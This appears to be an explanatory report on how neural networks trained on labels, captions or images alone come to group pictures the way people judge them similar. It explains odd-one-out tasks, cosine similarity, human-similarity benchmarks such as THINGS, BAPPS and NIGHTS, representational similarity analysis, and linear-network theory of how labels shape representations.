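# Human labels and human-like image similarity in neural networks

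## What it means for a network to group images as people do

Human-like image similarity in neural networks is the agreement between which pictures people judge to be alike and which pictures lie close together inside a network that learned only to name or describe them. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs match a target, such as the label "dog" for a photograph of a dog. Between picture and label, the network computes intermediate descriptions of the picture. The agreement with people appears in these descriptions, although nobody trained the network on similarity.

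Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of photographs from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with the internal representations of networks trained to classify objects. The best network accounted for 58% of the variance in the ratings of animals but only 19% for furniture. There is more than one explanation for this partial agreement.

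### Choosing the odd one out

A person shown photographs of a cat, a dog and a candelabra can easily pick the candelabra as the one least like the other two. Psychologists have used this odd-one-out task for decades, partly because participants don't have to rate similarity with a number, so differences in how people use a rating scale don't matter.

The third picture provides a context for comparing the other two. If a wolf replaces the candelabra, people may well pair the dog with the wolf instead of the cat. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) gathered 4.7 million such choices for *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, enough to average over many contexts and estimate how similar two objects seem in general. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives knife, table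 and candelabra as an example of a triplet with no clear answer. Because people disagree on such triplets, even a perfect model could match only about two thirds of individual answers.

A network has no opinion to report, so researchers compute a choice for it. They start from its representation of each picture: the list of numbers that the network computes for that picture at a given layer, a layer being one stage of the calculation. (Other names for the same list are features and embedding.) Real lists are long, 4,096 numbers in one layer of the widely used network VGG, and a single number in the list often has no plain meaning. What researchers compare is how the lists relate to one another. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the lists:

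cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Suppose a toy network has only three numbers per picture:

- cat: (4, 3, 0)
- dog: (3, 4, 0)
- candelabra: (0, 3, 4)

Each list has length 5, since 4² + 3² = 25. Cat and dog have a similarity of (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96, cat and candelabra 9 / 25 = 0.36, and dog and candelabra 12 / 25 = 0.48. Cat and dog are the closest pair, so the toy network's odd one out is the candelabra, which matches people's choice. A network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of matches over many such triplets. Researchers call it zero-shot when, as here, they have not fitted anything to human answers.

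Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the numbers in each list, so doubling all the cat's numbers leaves the similarity at 0.96. Some studies skip the division and use the plain sum of products, which does depend on size. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum. The choice rarely changes the results much, though Muttenthaler and colleagues found that cosine similarity nearly always did as well as the plain sum or better.

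A network can also contain the right information but give it too little weight. For example, a network might describe each picture with two numbers, one that tracks being an animal and one that tracks being green, with a lizard at (1, 2), a leaf at (0, 2) and a dog at (1, 0). If similarity is the sum of products, it is 4 for the lizard and leaf but only 1 for the lizard and dog, so the dog is the odd one out. Multiplying every picture's first number by 4 raises the similarity of the lizard and dog to 16 and leaves that of the lizard and leaf at 4, so the leaf becomes the odd one out.

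A linear probe is a linear transformation that can stretch, shrink and mix the network's features. Researchers fit it to human choices while the network stays frozen, then test it on held-out images. In the 2022 study, the fitting procedure turned the three similarities in each triplet into probabilities and adjusted the transformation to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large adjustments. A good probe score is therefore a weaker finding than a good zero-shot score. It shows only that the human grouping can be recovered from the features, not that the network's distances between images already follow that grouping.

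### What the networks learn from

The networks in this literature differ mainly in their training signal, the information that training rewards them for predicting.

Supervised networks learn to predict category labels that people assigned to images. The standard source is ImageNet, whose best-known version has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network trained on it outputs 1,000 raw class scores, called logits. Most comparisons with people use either the logits or the layer just before them, called the penultimate layer. Image-text models such as CLIP learn to match images with their captions, which are whatever text people happened to write and can give more detail than a label, such as that a dog is asleep on a sofa. Self-supervised networks learn from images alone. Many learn to recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph, while others learn to reassemble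 a scrambled image or work out how far an image has been rotated. Untrained networks keep their random starting values. They serve as a baseline because any agreement with people must come from the network's design and the images.

None of these signals contains a similarity rating. An ImageNet label records that a photograph shows a Dalmatian, but not that a Dalmatian is more like a beagle than a candelabra, and the standard training target treats "beagle" and "candelabra" as equally wrong. Self-supervised training comes closest because it rewards similarity, but only between the network's representations of copies of the same picture, and no person judges how similar the images are.

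Psychologists distinguish between naming an object at the subordinate level (Dalmatian), the basic level (dog) and the superordinate level (animal). ImageNet labels dogs at the subordinate level, with 120 breeds among its 1,000 categories, and its labels don't mark a Dalmatian as an animal. People's similarity judgements, however, have strong structure at the superordinate level. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (2013) reports that the top division in people's similarity judgements of object photographs is between animate and inanimate things. A network trained on ImageNet that places Dalmatians nearer to fish than to boots has therefore not learned this directly from the labels.

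### Two things called similarity

The same name also refers to an older, narrower question about which of two altered copies of a photograph, such as one blurred and one with added noise, looks closer to the original. Engineers who build image compression or sharpening software need a formula that matches people's judgments, which researchers call a perceptual metric.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge the similarity of image patches with a wide range of distortions. They used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels to reduce the influence of what the picture showed. Distances between network features matched people's judgments better than traditional formulas did. This held for both supervised and self-supervised networks, but an untrained network did much worse. Zhang and colleagues considered these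 results consistent with the idea that perceptual similarity is a by-product of representations tuned to predict important structure in the world.

That result concerns how much an altered picture differs from its original, while the example of the cat, the dog and the candelabra concerns how alike different objects seem. A network can do well on the first and badly on the second. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe direct evidence of this difference inside networks, where the features that best match judgements of distortion come from intermediate layers of small networks, whereas those that best match odd-one-out choices come from the final layers.

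Even for different objects, similarity depends on which properties people compare. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle depends on whether color or shape counts. The usual odd-one-out instructions deliberately leave this choice open. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) describes a version in which the instructions specified whether to compare the same objects by appearance, use or context. A network's agreement with human similarity judgments therefore always depends on the question people were answering.

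### Three explanations

One explanation is that networks learn to group images as people do from the labels. People's categories are not arbitrary, and people who label photographs put their knowledge of those categories into the training data. A network that learns to reproduce the labels would absorb some of that knowledge. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, note that human annotation draws on knowledge about how people categorise images. If this explanation is right, changing the labels while keeping the images should change how the network groups things, labels that cut across human categories should reduce its agreement with people, and a network that never had labels or captions should also agree with people less. Mehta and Bonner provide one piece of evidence that the content of the labels matters.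 Networks they trained on categories derived from raw pixel statistics matched recordings from visual cortex worse than an untrained network did.

Networks may group images as people do because things in the world fall into natural groups, such as cats and candelabras, which any sufficiently good learner finds with or without names. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the boldest version of this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that pictures and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and that networks trained on either converge on a shared statistical model of it. Part of their reasoning is that fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, so the more a network has to do, the less it can differ from other capable networks. If this explains the agreement with people, human labels should be unnecessary, and more capable networks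 should match human judgements more closely whatever their training signal.

That inference has a gap, because networks could converge on one another without converging on us. Huh and colleagues address this by suggesting that brains face the same problem of extracting structure from the same world, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides some. Across 162 networks, the components of a representation that recurred in many other networks predicted people's odd-one-out choices with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the idiosyncratic components and 33% for guessing.

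The convergence itself is also disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger networks increasingly agree on which images are near neighbours, but that the trend in overall similarity largely disappears after correcting for inflated scores. Networks that agree only on near neighbours might all pair the cat with the dog but could still disagree on whether a dog is closer to a fish or to a boot.

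A network that grouped images only by surface features such as colour and texture would often agree with people, without grouping anything by kind. Animals tend to be curved and furry, tools straight and shiny, and fruit brightly coloured. If this explains the agreement, the agreement should fail where appearance is a poor guide to category. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes such a failure in a standard image classifier, which places lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. However, a network's use of surface cues does little to show whether it groups images as people do, because people use them too. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* cites evidence that people can tell animals from inanimate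 objects above chance when only simpler visual features remain.

These accounts can all be true together. People probably coined the word "dog" partly because dogs look alike, so labels and image structure are related from the start, and a network may use texture to learn to predict labels. Experiments can test cases where the accounts imply different results. If a self-supervised network matched people's groupings as well as a supervised one did, that would be evidence against the need for labels. Evidence against a purely surface account would come from a network that grouped the lizard with the dog despite the lizard's green skin.

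### A working test for a human-like concept

In this report, a human-like concept is a grouping of images that holds when surface appearance changes and that carries over to new cases as people's groupings do. The definition is narrow because the word "concept" invites arguments about what a network understands.

Both halves can be tested. For the first, one can change an object's look and keep its category, as *From photos to sketches* did by having people judge the same objects in different kinds of depiction. One can also keep the look nearly constant and change the category. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, used pictures that look like a dog one way up and like a boot when rotated. People found a target faster among pictures of the opposite kind, animate among inanimate or the reverse, although each image's two versions differed only in rotation.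 For the second half, one can give the network a single lizard as an example of an animal and check whether it extends the group to dogs and fish or to ferns.

The definition applies to one grouping at one level at a time, so a network might meet it for "dog" but not for "animal". Muttenthaler and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks typically show a similar pattern, capturing relations among dog breeds better than the relation between dogs and fish, which look different but are both animate.

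Whether a network groups images as people do matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's internals what it is computing. If a feature responds to a group of pictures that people also recognise as a group, a person can name the feature and check the name against new pictures. A feature that responds to a mixture with no human counterpart will go unnamed or, worse, be given the wrong name.

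Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, split the representations of six networks into thousands of separate features. They showed people example images for a feature and asked them either to click where it would respond in a new picture or to describe it in words. Networks that agreed better with people's broad similarity judgements had features that people located more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.84). Agreement on fine visual detail showed no such relation. These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only six networks, and on a second set of broad judgements the correlation was also positive but not statistically significant.

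The supervised network also beat all four of the newer image-text and self-supervised networks of comparable size, as expected if labels make features easier for people to name, though those networks differ in much besides labels. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from the self-supervised network DINOv2, even though it came last both on locating features and on whether different people gave the same description. This is a reason to be wary of trusting a feature because it seems easy to name.

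## The benchmarks of human similarity judgements

Researchers who compare networks with people mostly use a few shared benchmarks. Each consists of a fixed set of pictures, a record of people's answers about them, and a rule for scoring a network against those answers. People agree with one another much more about some pictures than others, so a score of 65% would be close to perfect on one of these benchmarks and mediocre on another.

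### Damaged copies of one picture

The older sets come from research on image quality, where engineers wanted to predict how bad a damaged picture looks to a viewer. TID2013, a popular one, applies 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths to each of 25 photographs, which gives 3,000 damaged images. Each image has an average opinion score, based on about 500,000 human judgements across the whole set. A perceptual metric does well if it ranks the damaged images in the same order as these scores. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the size of the numbers. It is 1 when the orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

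Zhang and colleagues saw a weakness in sets like this, which have many judgements but very few pictures and distortions. A metric might work well on those 24 distortions and fail on new ones. Their own benchmark, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), has a very large number of examples with only a few judgements on each. It has about 425 kinds of distortion. Twenty are ordinary edits such as blur, noise, colour shifts, warping and JPEG compression, and another 308 apply two such edits in a row. The rest come from 96 small neural networks that Zhang and colleagues trained briefly on tasks such as removing noise or adding colour, to collect the kinds of flaws that such software produces. A separate part of BAPPS contains the output of real programs that enlarge pictures, sharpen video, colour black-and-white images or fill in missing video frames.

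In the main task, a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), people chose which of two altered patches was closer to the original. They took about three seconds over each choice. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of these judgements, two for each example in the data for training metrics and five for each example in the data for testing them.

Zhang and colleagues kept the patches small partly to limit the influence of what a picture shows, so BAPPS is almost no use for testing whether a network groups dogs with cats. They also did so because no feasible number of judgements could cover a reasonable share of all full-sized images. Even a colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. A practical reason was that much image-generating software already trained on patches.

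Answers to two-way choices may partly reflect a strategy, because a participant can decide to attend to colour and ignore sharpness, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a test with a correct answer. Participants saw an original patch for one second and, after a quarter-second gap, a second patch, and said whether the two were the same or different. This test added 28,800 judgements to the 484,000 two-way choices, with three judgements for each of 9,600 altered patches. People called 28% of the altered patches the same as the original. To score a metric, one sorts the pairs from smallest to largest distance and checks whether the pairs that people confused come first.

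### A "human" score that a metric can beat

People often disagree on the two-way choices in BAPPS, so a metric's score on each one is the share of people who made the same choice as the metric. If four of five people prefer the left patch, a metric that picks the left patch earns 0.80, and one that picks the right patch earns 0.20.

A typical person does worse than the first metric. With probability 0.8 they pick the left patch and agree with 80% of people, and with probability 0.2 they pick the right patch and agree with 20%, so their expected score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In general, if a share p of people prefer one patch, a typical person scores p² + (1 − p)², while the best possible metric scores p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A metric can therefore beat the typical person by always choosing the majority's answer, even if it doesn't perceive the images any better.

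Zhang and colleagues report an average "human" score of 73.9% across the six test sets in BAPPS. They calculated it with the typical-person formula, so it isn't an upper limit. Five votes can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. For these splits, the typical person scores 1, 0.68 or 0.52, and the best possible metric scores 1, 0.80 or 0.60. If the typical person averages 0.739 over any mixture of these splits, the best possible metric averages between 0.78 and 0.84, which is the range for the true limit. Random guessing scores 50%, so mistaking 73.9% for the upper limit makes a metric look considerably closer to perfect than it is.

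People also agreed much more on the deliberate distortions in BAPPS than on the output of real programs, where the two versions often differ subtly. The typical-person score is 82.6% for the distortions and 69.5% for the program output.

### Different pictures of the same kind of thing

Two photographs of a dog can differ in pose, viewpoint, background and colouring. Patch benchmarks miss these differences because the patches are too small, and most object benchmarks miss them because they compare different kinds of object. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) introduced the NIGHTS dataset to fill this gap and used it to train a perceptual metric.

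They made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program. All three images in a triplet came from the same short prompt, which named a category from the labels of existing datasets such as ImageNet. One image served as the reference, and people chose which of the other two was more similar to it.

NIGHTS differs from the other benchmarks in how strictly Fu and colleagues selected its triplets. They wanted nearly automatic judgements that all observers shared. They started with 100,000 triplets, showed them to people over ten rounds, and dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed with the earlier votes. The final set contains 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes. *DiffSim* (2024), which uses the 2,120 test triplets, computes the similarity of the reference to each candidate, takes the more similar candidate as the model's choice, and compares it with people's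 choice. Guessing gives 50%, and the recorded votes are unanimous, so they don't prevent a model from reaching 100%.

NIGHTS achieves this clean ceiling by leaving out about four fifths of the original triplets, including all those on which people disagreed. A high score therefore shows that a network's choices match people's when people agree, but not whether the same cases are difficult for the network and for people.

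*DiffSim* also applies this format to a newer collection, DreamBench++, in which people rated how similar generated images were to an original. The original becomes the reference, two of its generated versions become the candidates, and the one rated more similar counts as closer. This gives 937 triplets.

### Odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects

The largest of these benchmarks for pictures of different objects is the set of odd-one-out choices based on THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 concrete objects with English names. The odd-one-out task uses one photograph of each object. The first release had 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers, and Hebart and colleagues later extended it to 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people.

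The 1,854 objects can form 1.06 billion different triplets, and even the extended set covers less than half a percent of them. This is enough for broad comparisons because the choices follow regular patterns. Hebart and colleagues summarised them with a statistical model that scores every object on a limited number of dimensions, such as "colourful" or "animal-related", and predicts the odd one out from those scores. Tripling the data didn't improve the model's predictions, which were already close to the best possible, but it raised the number of dimensions from 49 to 66. For instance, the extra data let the model separate being a plant from being green, which it had previously combined.

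The researchers estimated the ceiling of about two thirds by collecting 25 answers for each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets. If 17 of 25 people pick the same picture, no model can match more than 17 of those 25 answers. Across the 1,000 triplets, the highest achievable accuracy was 67.22%, give or take about one percentage point. Guessing gives 33.3%, which leaves a range of about 34 points, so a network with an accuracy of 50% is roughly halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

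Published ceilings for THINGS vary slightly, which matters when a paper expresses a result as a share of the ceiling. Muttenthaler and colleagues used 66.67% in 2025, while Hebart and colleagues report values from 67.67% to 68.91%.

Hebart and colleagues report in their extended data that people shown the same triplet twice repeated their answer about 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some participants may have remembered their answer. Still, the gap between 86% and 68% suggests that much of the disagreement comes from fairly consistent individual differences in what people count as similar, rather than from carelessness. The 67% ceiling applies to a model that gives everybody the same answer, and a model fitted to one person could in principle exceed it.

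The THINGS triplets also include few comparisons between similar objects, because the researchers drew the objects at random. Triplets of three birds or three kinds of fruit are rare, and no triplet contains two photographs of the same kind of object.

### Ratings, arrangements and representational similarity analysis

Some benchmarks record a similarity for every pair of images in a small set. Peterson and colleagues collected six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables, and a mixed set called "various". Each set has 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people across the six sets. Five of the sets each contain only one kind of thing, so they test finer distinctions than most THINGS triplets do.

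Rating every pair of images is slow, since even 118 images make 6,903 pairs. In a multi-arrangement task, participants instead drag images around a computer screen so that similar ones lie close together, and researchers infer the similarities from the distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two such datasets in 2022, each with 20 participants. One has 118 natural images from ImageNet. The other has 144 images, with three photographs of each of 48 kinds of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that participants were instructed to form meaningful clusters, which probably led them to arrange the images more by what the objects are than by how the pictures look.

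The standard way to compare such data with a network is representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. One makes a table of similarities between all pairs of images from people's judgements, makes a second table for the same images from the network's representations, and correlates the two. Each pair counts once. The following invented example has four images and therefore six pairs:

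| Pair | People's rating (0–10) | People's rank | Network similarity | Network's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| dog, lizard | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| cat, lizard | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 4 |
| lizard, leaf | 2 | 4 | 0.70 | 2 |
| cat, leaf | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| dog, leaf | 0 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

The ratings and the network's similarities are on different scales, which is why the comparison usually relies on ranks. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

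ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and each d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. The differences here are 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. With n = 6, the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83.

Despite this apparently strong agreement, the network places the lizard closer to the leaf than to the dog or the cat, an error expected from grouping by colour rather than by kind. It would therefore give the wrong answer on an odd-one-out triplet of dog, lizard and leaf. RSA summarises the whole table in one number, so a few revealing errors may barely change the score when most pairs are easy.

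Different papers can also report agreement in different units. Peterson and colleagues report the squared correlation, which is the share of variance explained. Their best network's 58% for animals corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, so the same agreement looks weaker in their units than in a paper that reports plain correlations.

The highest correlation a network could reach varies by dataset, because it is lower when people disagree more. Peterson and colleagues list the reliability of the human ratings for each set, from 0.90 for animals and 0.83 for automobiles down to 0.65 for furniture, 0.62 for vegetables and 0.57 for fruits. People agree less about furniture than about animals, but the difference is far too small to account for the drop from 58% to 19% in the variance that the network explained.

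### Three degrees of abstraction

None of the object benchmarks so far was built to show at which level of naming a network departs from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues published one in 2025 for this purpose, called Levels. It uses the odd-one-out task with photographs from ImageNet and has three types of triplet:

- Coarse-grained triplets show three images from three different categories.
- Fine-grained triplets show three images from the same category.
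- Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

In *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) merged the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 717 broader groups, because a random draw from ImageNet would have produced far too many dogs. They put all the dog breeds in one group and sampled evenly from the groups. For a fine-grained dog triplet, they picked one breed and took all three photographs from it. The fine-grained part of Levels therefore covers differences within a class, such as pose, colouring and setting. It doesn't test whether a network relates one breed to another as people do.

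The final dataset contains the answers of 473 people, each of whom saw 330 triplets and had up to 15 seconds to answer each one. Muttenthaler and colleagues told participants that they could base their choices on meaning or appearance. The researchers mixed in 16 triplets with an obvious answer and excluded 19 participants who got more than a tenth of them wrong. Five people judged each triplet.

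A network scores a point when its choice matches the majority's. The researchers estimated human agreement by leaving out one person at a time and checking that person's answer against the majority of the others. Agreement was 61.92% for coarse-grained triplets, 65.92% for fine-grained ones and 89.21% for class boundaries. They call these figures noise ceilings, but a network can exceed them, as with BAPPS. If people split 4–1 on a triplet, each of the four agrees with the majority of the others and the fifth doesn't, so human agreement is 80%, while a network that picks the majority's answer scores 100%. A score above the "ceiling" on Levels therefore means that the network predicts the majority better than a single participant does. The Levels figures also aren't directly comparable with the 67.22% for THINGS, which is an estimate of the best achievable accuracy.

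Levels also includes people's response times. Born and colleagues found that participants answered fastest and agreed most on class-boundary triplets. With these times, researchers can also test whether a network's three similarities are nearly equal, a sign of uncertainty, on the triplets where people were slow.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Levels. According to Born's *Human Evaluation (HumanEval) Codebook* (2024), its original purpose was to check whether artificial judgements, generated by models already adjusted to match people, agree with real people's judgements. Its designers were therefore also developing a method that they would test on it. Its photographs and categories also come from ImageNet, so the class-boundary triplets test almost the same distinction that an ImageNet classifier learns from its labels. Good performance on these triplets is much less surprising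 than good performance on coarse-grained triplets, where the labels give no direct guidance.

### What each benchmark can detect

The benchmarks differ in the kind of similarity they can measure. None of the object benchmarks is designed to separate appearance from category, so a network that groups pictures by fur or greenery can get part of the score on each one.

| Benchmark | What people did | Chance and ceiling | What it can detect |
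|---|---|---|---|
| TID2013 | Judged 3,000 damaged versions of 25 photographs | Rank correlation; 0 means no relation | Whether a metric orders common kinds of damage as viewers do |
| BAPPS, two-way choice | Chose the closer of two altered patches | Chance 50%; typical person 73.9%; best possible 78–84% | Sensitivity to blur, noise, warping and software flaws |
| BAPPS, same or different | Said whether two patches were identical | Scored by how early confused pairs rank | Which changes people fail to notice |
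| NIGHTS | Chose the closer of two generated pictures of one kind of thing | Chance 50%; ceiling 100% on the recorded votes | Agreement on pose, layout and colour where people are unanimous |
| THINGS triplets | Picked the odd one out of three different objects | Chance 33.3%; ceiling 67.22% | Broad groupings across 1,854 kinds of object |
| Multi-arrangement sets | Arranged 118 or 144 images by similarity | Rank correlation; ceiling depends on agreement among participants | The overall structure of a small set of images |
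| Peterson sets | Rated pairs from 0 to 10 | Variance explained; human reliability 0.57–0.90 | Graded differences within a domain, such as fruit, and across domains in the mixed set |
| Levels | Picked the odd one out at three degrees of abstraction | Chance 33.3%; human agreement 61.92%, 65.92% and 89.21% | Whether a network departs from people on broad, fine or class-boundary distinctions |

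## How learning to predict labels shapes the distances between images

A standard ImageNet classifier is trained with one-hot labels, which are lists with a 1 for the photograph's correct category and a 0 for each of the other 999. With only three categories, the label for dog would be (1, 0, 0), cat (0, 1, 0) and car (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between any two different labels is 0, so the labels make a dog exactly as different from a cat as from a car. Yet classifiers trained this way have features with graded similarities that partly match people's ratings. In mathematical models of learning, such similarities can come from overlap between the labels, for example if dogs and cats share the extra label "animal", or from overlap between the images themselves.

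### Learning one distinction at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how a deep linear network learns. This is a very simple kind of network whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Ordinary networks also have a non-linear step, such as setting negative numbers to zero. In their linear network, one set of weights turns an input into a hidden representation, the list of numbers in the middle layer, and a second set turns that list into outputs.

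In one example, the network learns which properties belong to a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, and each item has a property of its own, such as flying or having petals. Singular value decomposition splits the associations between items and properties into patterns called modes. Each mode links a contrast among the items to a contrast among the properties, and has a strength, s. The mode that contrasts animals with plants is stronger than the one that contrasts the canary with the salmon, because it accounts for more of the data.

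If training starts from small random weights, the network learns each mode independently of the others. A mode's strength inside the network, a, grows over time t along an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the mode's starting strength and τ sets the pace of learning. The time to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, so a mode twice as strong takes about half as long. The network therefore separates animals from plants first and birds from fish later. A network with a single set of weights can compute the same outputs, but it learns all its modes at about the same time.

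Because the network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly first rises and only later falls. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. They also point to an older simulation in which a non-linear network learned these distinctions in the same order.

### Dog, cat and car

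A network can produce the same outputs with many sets of weights. For example, multiplying a hidden unit's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged but alters the distances between hidden representations. Predicting the labels correctly therefore doesn't determine which images lie close together.

The solution with the smallest weights does determine it. To carry a mode of strength s, the two sets of weights need strengths p and q with p × q = s, and p² + q² is smallest when both equal √s. Each mode then has strength √s in the hidden representation and s in the outputs. Similarity multiplies two lists together, which squares these strengths. If H is the table of hidden similarities between all pairs of items and Y is the table of output similarities, then

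Y = H²,

where squaring means matrix multiplication of the table by itself. Both tables contain plain sums of products, and dividing by the lengths of the lists afterwards gives the cosines. Any two networks that solve the same task with the smallest weights have the same H, even if their individual hidden numbers look quite different. Saxe and colleagues found that networks with small starting weights come close to this. Two networks with large starting weights learned the same outputs but had different similarities.

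Suppose the inputs for dog, cat and car have nothing in common. If the only labels are dog, cat and car, Y has a 1 for each item paired with itself and a 0 for every other pair. Y is then its own square root, so the cosine similarity between the hidden representations of dog and cat is 0.

Now add a fourth output, "animal". The labels become (1, 0, 0, 1) for dog, (0, 1, 0, 1) for cat and (0, 0, 1, 0) for car, and Y becomes:

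| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two modes involve the dog and the cat. One captures what they have in common and contributes 2 + 1 = 3 to Y, and the other captures how they differ and contributes 2 − 1 = 1. Taking the square root of the table replaces 3 with √3 and leaves 1 as it is. In H, the similarity of the dog to the cat is then (√3 − 1)/2, and that of the dog to itself is (√3 + 1)/2. The cosine is

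(√3 − 1) / (√3 + 1) ≈ 0.27.

The cosine between dog and car stays at 0. One shared label is enough to make the dog's hidden-layer representation closer to the cat's than to the car's, although the training data did not specify how similar any two items were. The dog and cat are less similar in the hidden layer than in the labels, where their cosine is 0.5.

The similarity between dog and cat also changes during training. At any moment their cosine is (a₁ − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂), where a₁ is the current strength of the common mode and a₂ is that of the difference. If both start at 0.001, the common mode grows first, and the cosine rises from 0 to about 0.85 before falling to 0.27. A network that stops training early can therefore group the animals much more tightly than a fully trained one.

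### When labels are only names

Most ImageNet classifiers never receive a label such as "animal", so any similarity between dogs and cats has to come from the photographs. Saxe and colleagues' formula can't show how, because it assumes that the inputs are almost uncorrelated, while photographs of dogs and cats both show fur, ears and legs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives formulas that don't need this assumption.

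In their result for one-hot labels and the smallest weights, H is instead the square root of the table of similarities between the inputs. Suppose that the dog and the cat each have their own input feature and also share a feature for fur. The inputs are then (1, 0, 0, 1) for dog, (0, 1, 0, 1) for cat and (0, 0, 1, 0) for car. These are the same lists as the labels in the previous example, so the hidden cosine between dog and cat is again 0.27, even though they share no label.

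A misleading visual feature has the same effect. Suppose a toy network learns about a dog, a lizard and a leaf, and the lizard and the leaf share the visual feature "green". With one-hot labels, the lizard has a hidden cosine of 0.27 with the leaf and 0 with the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the dog and the lizard also share the label "animal", Braun and colleagues' formula gives the lizard a cosine of 0.26 with both the dog and the leaf, so the shared label exactly offsets the shared visual feature.

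Labels can also shape similarity indirectly, by determining which visual features the network keeps. The smallest-weight solution drops any input feature that doesn't help predict the labels. If the labels name kinds of object, the network keeps fur because it helps tell dogs and cats from cars, and drops the photograph's brightness if it is unrelated to the object. If the labels recorded brightness instead, the network would drop fur. One-hot labels can therefore affect how similar the network's representations of a dog and a cat are, even though the labels contain no information about that similarity.

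All of this depends on which quantities training keeps small. Braun and colleagues also solved a case in which the hidden numbers and the outgoing weights are as small as possible, with no limit on the incoming weights. In that case, the cosine between dog and cat is 0 even though both have fur. The network can use large incoming weights to amplify whatever distinguishes the two animals until every class is equally far from every other.

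### Neural collapse

Something close to this happens in real classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of networks on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, and continued long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. The penultimate-layer features of images with the same label became nearly identical, while the class averages moved towards equal distances from one another.

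After the overall average is subtracted from every list, the cosine between any two of the C class averages approaches −1/(C − 1). This limit is −0.5 for three classes and about −0.001 for 1,000, where the averages are almost at right angles. A fully collapsed classifier would be no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another. It would also fail as a model of human similarity, because it would treat a dog, a cat and a car as equally similar to one another.

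Any graded similarity in a classifier at this layer must therefore be structure that collapse hasn't erased. It may survive partly because most comparisons with people use new images, whereas Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on the training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that a standard network's features did not collapse in the same way on test images. They also describe settings where more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new images and new tasks. But the evidence is mixed, since Galanti and colleagues concluded that collapse does carry over to test images and even to new classes.

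In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) looked for structure that remains even in the training images. They point out that the usual mathematical explanation of collapse treats each image's features as numbers that training can set freely. Such a model leaves out the content of the images, so that content can't affect its results.

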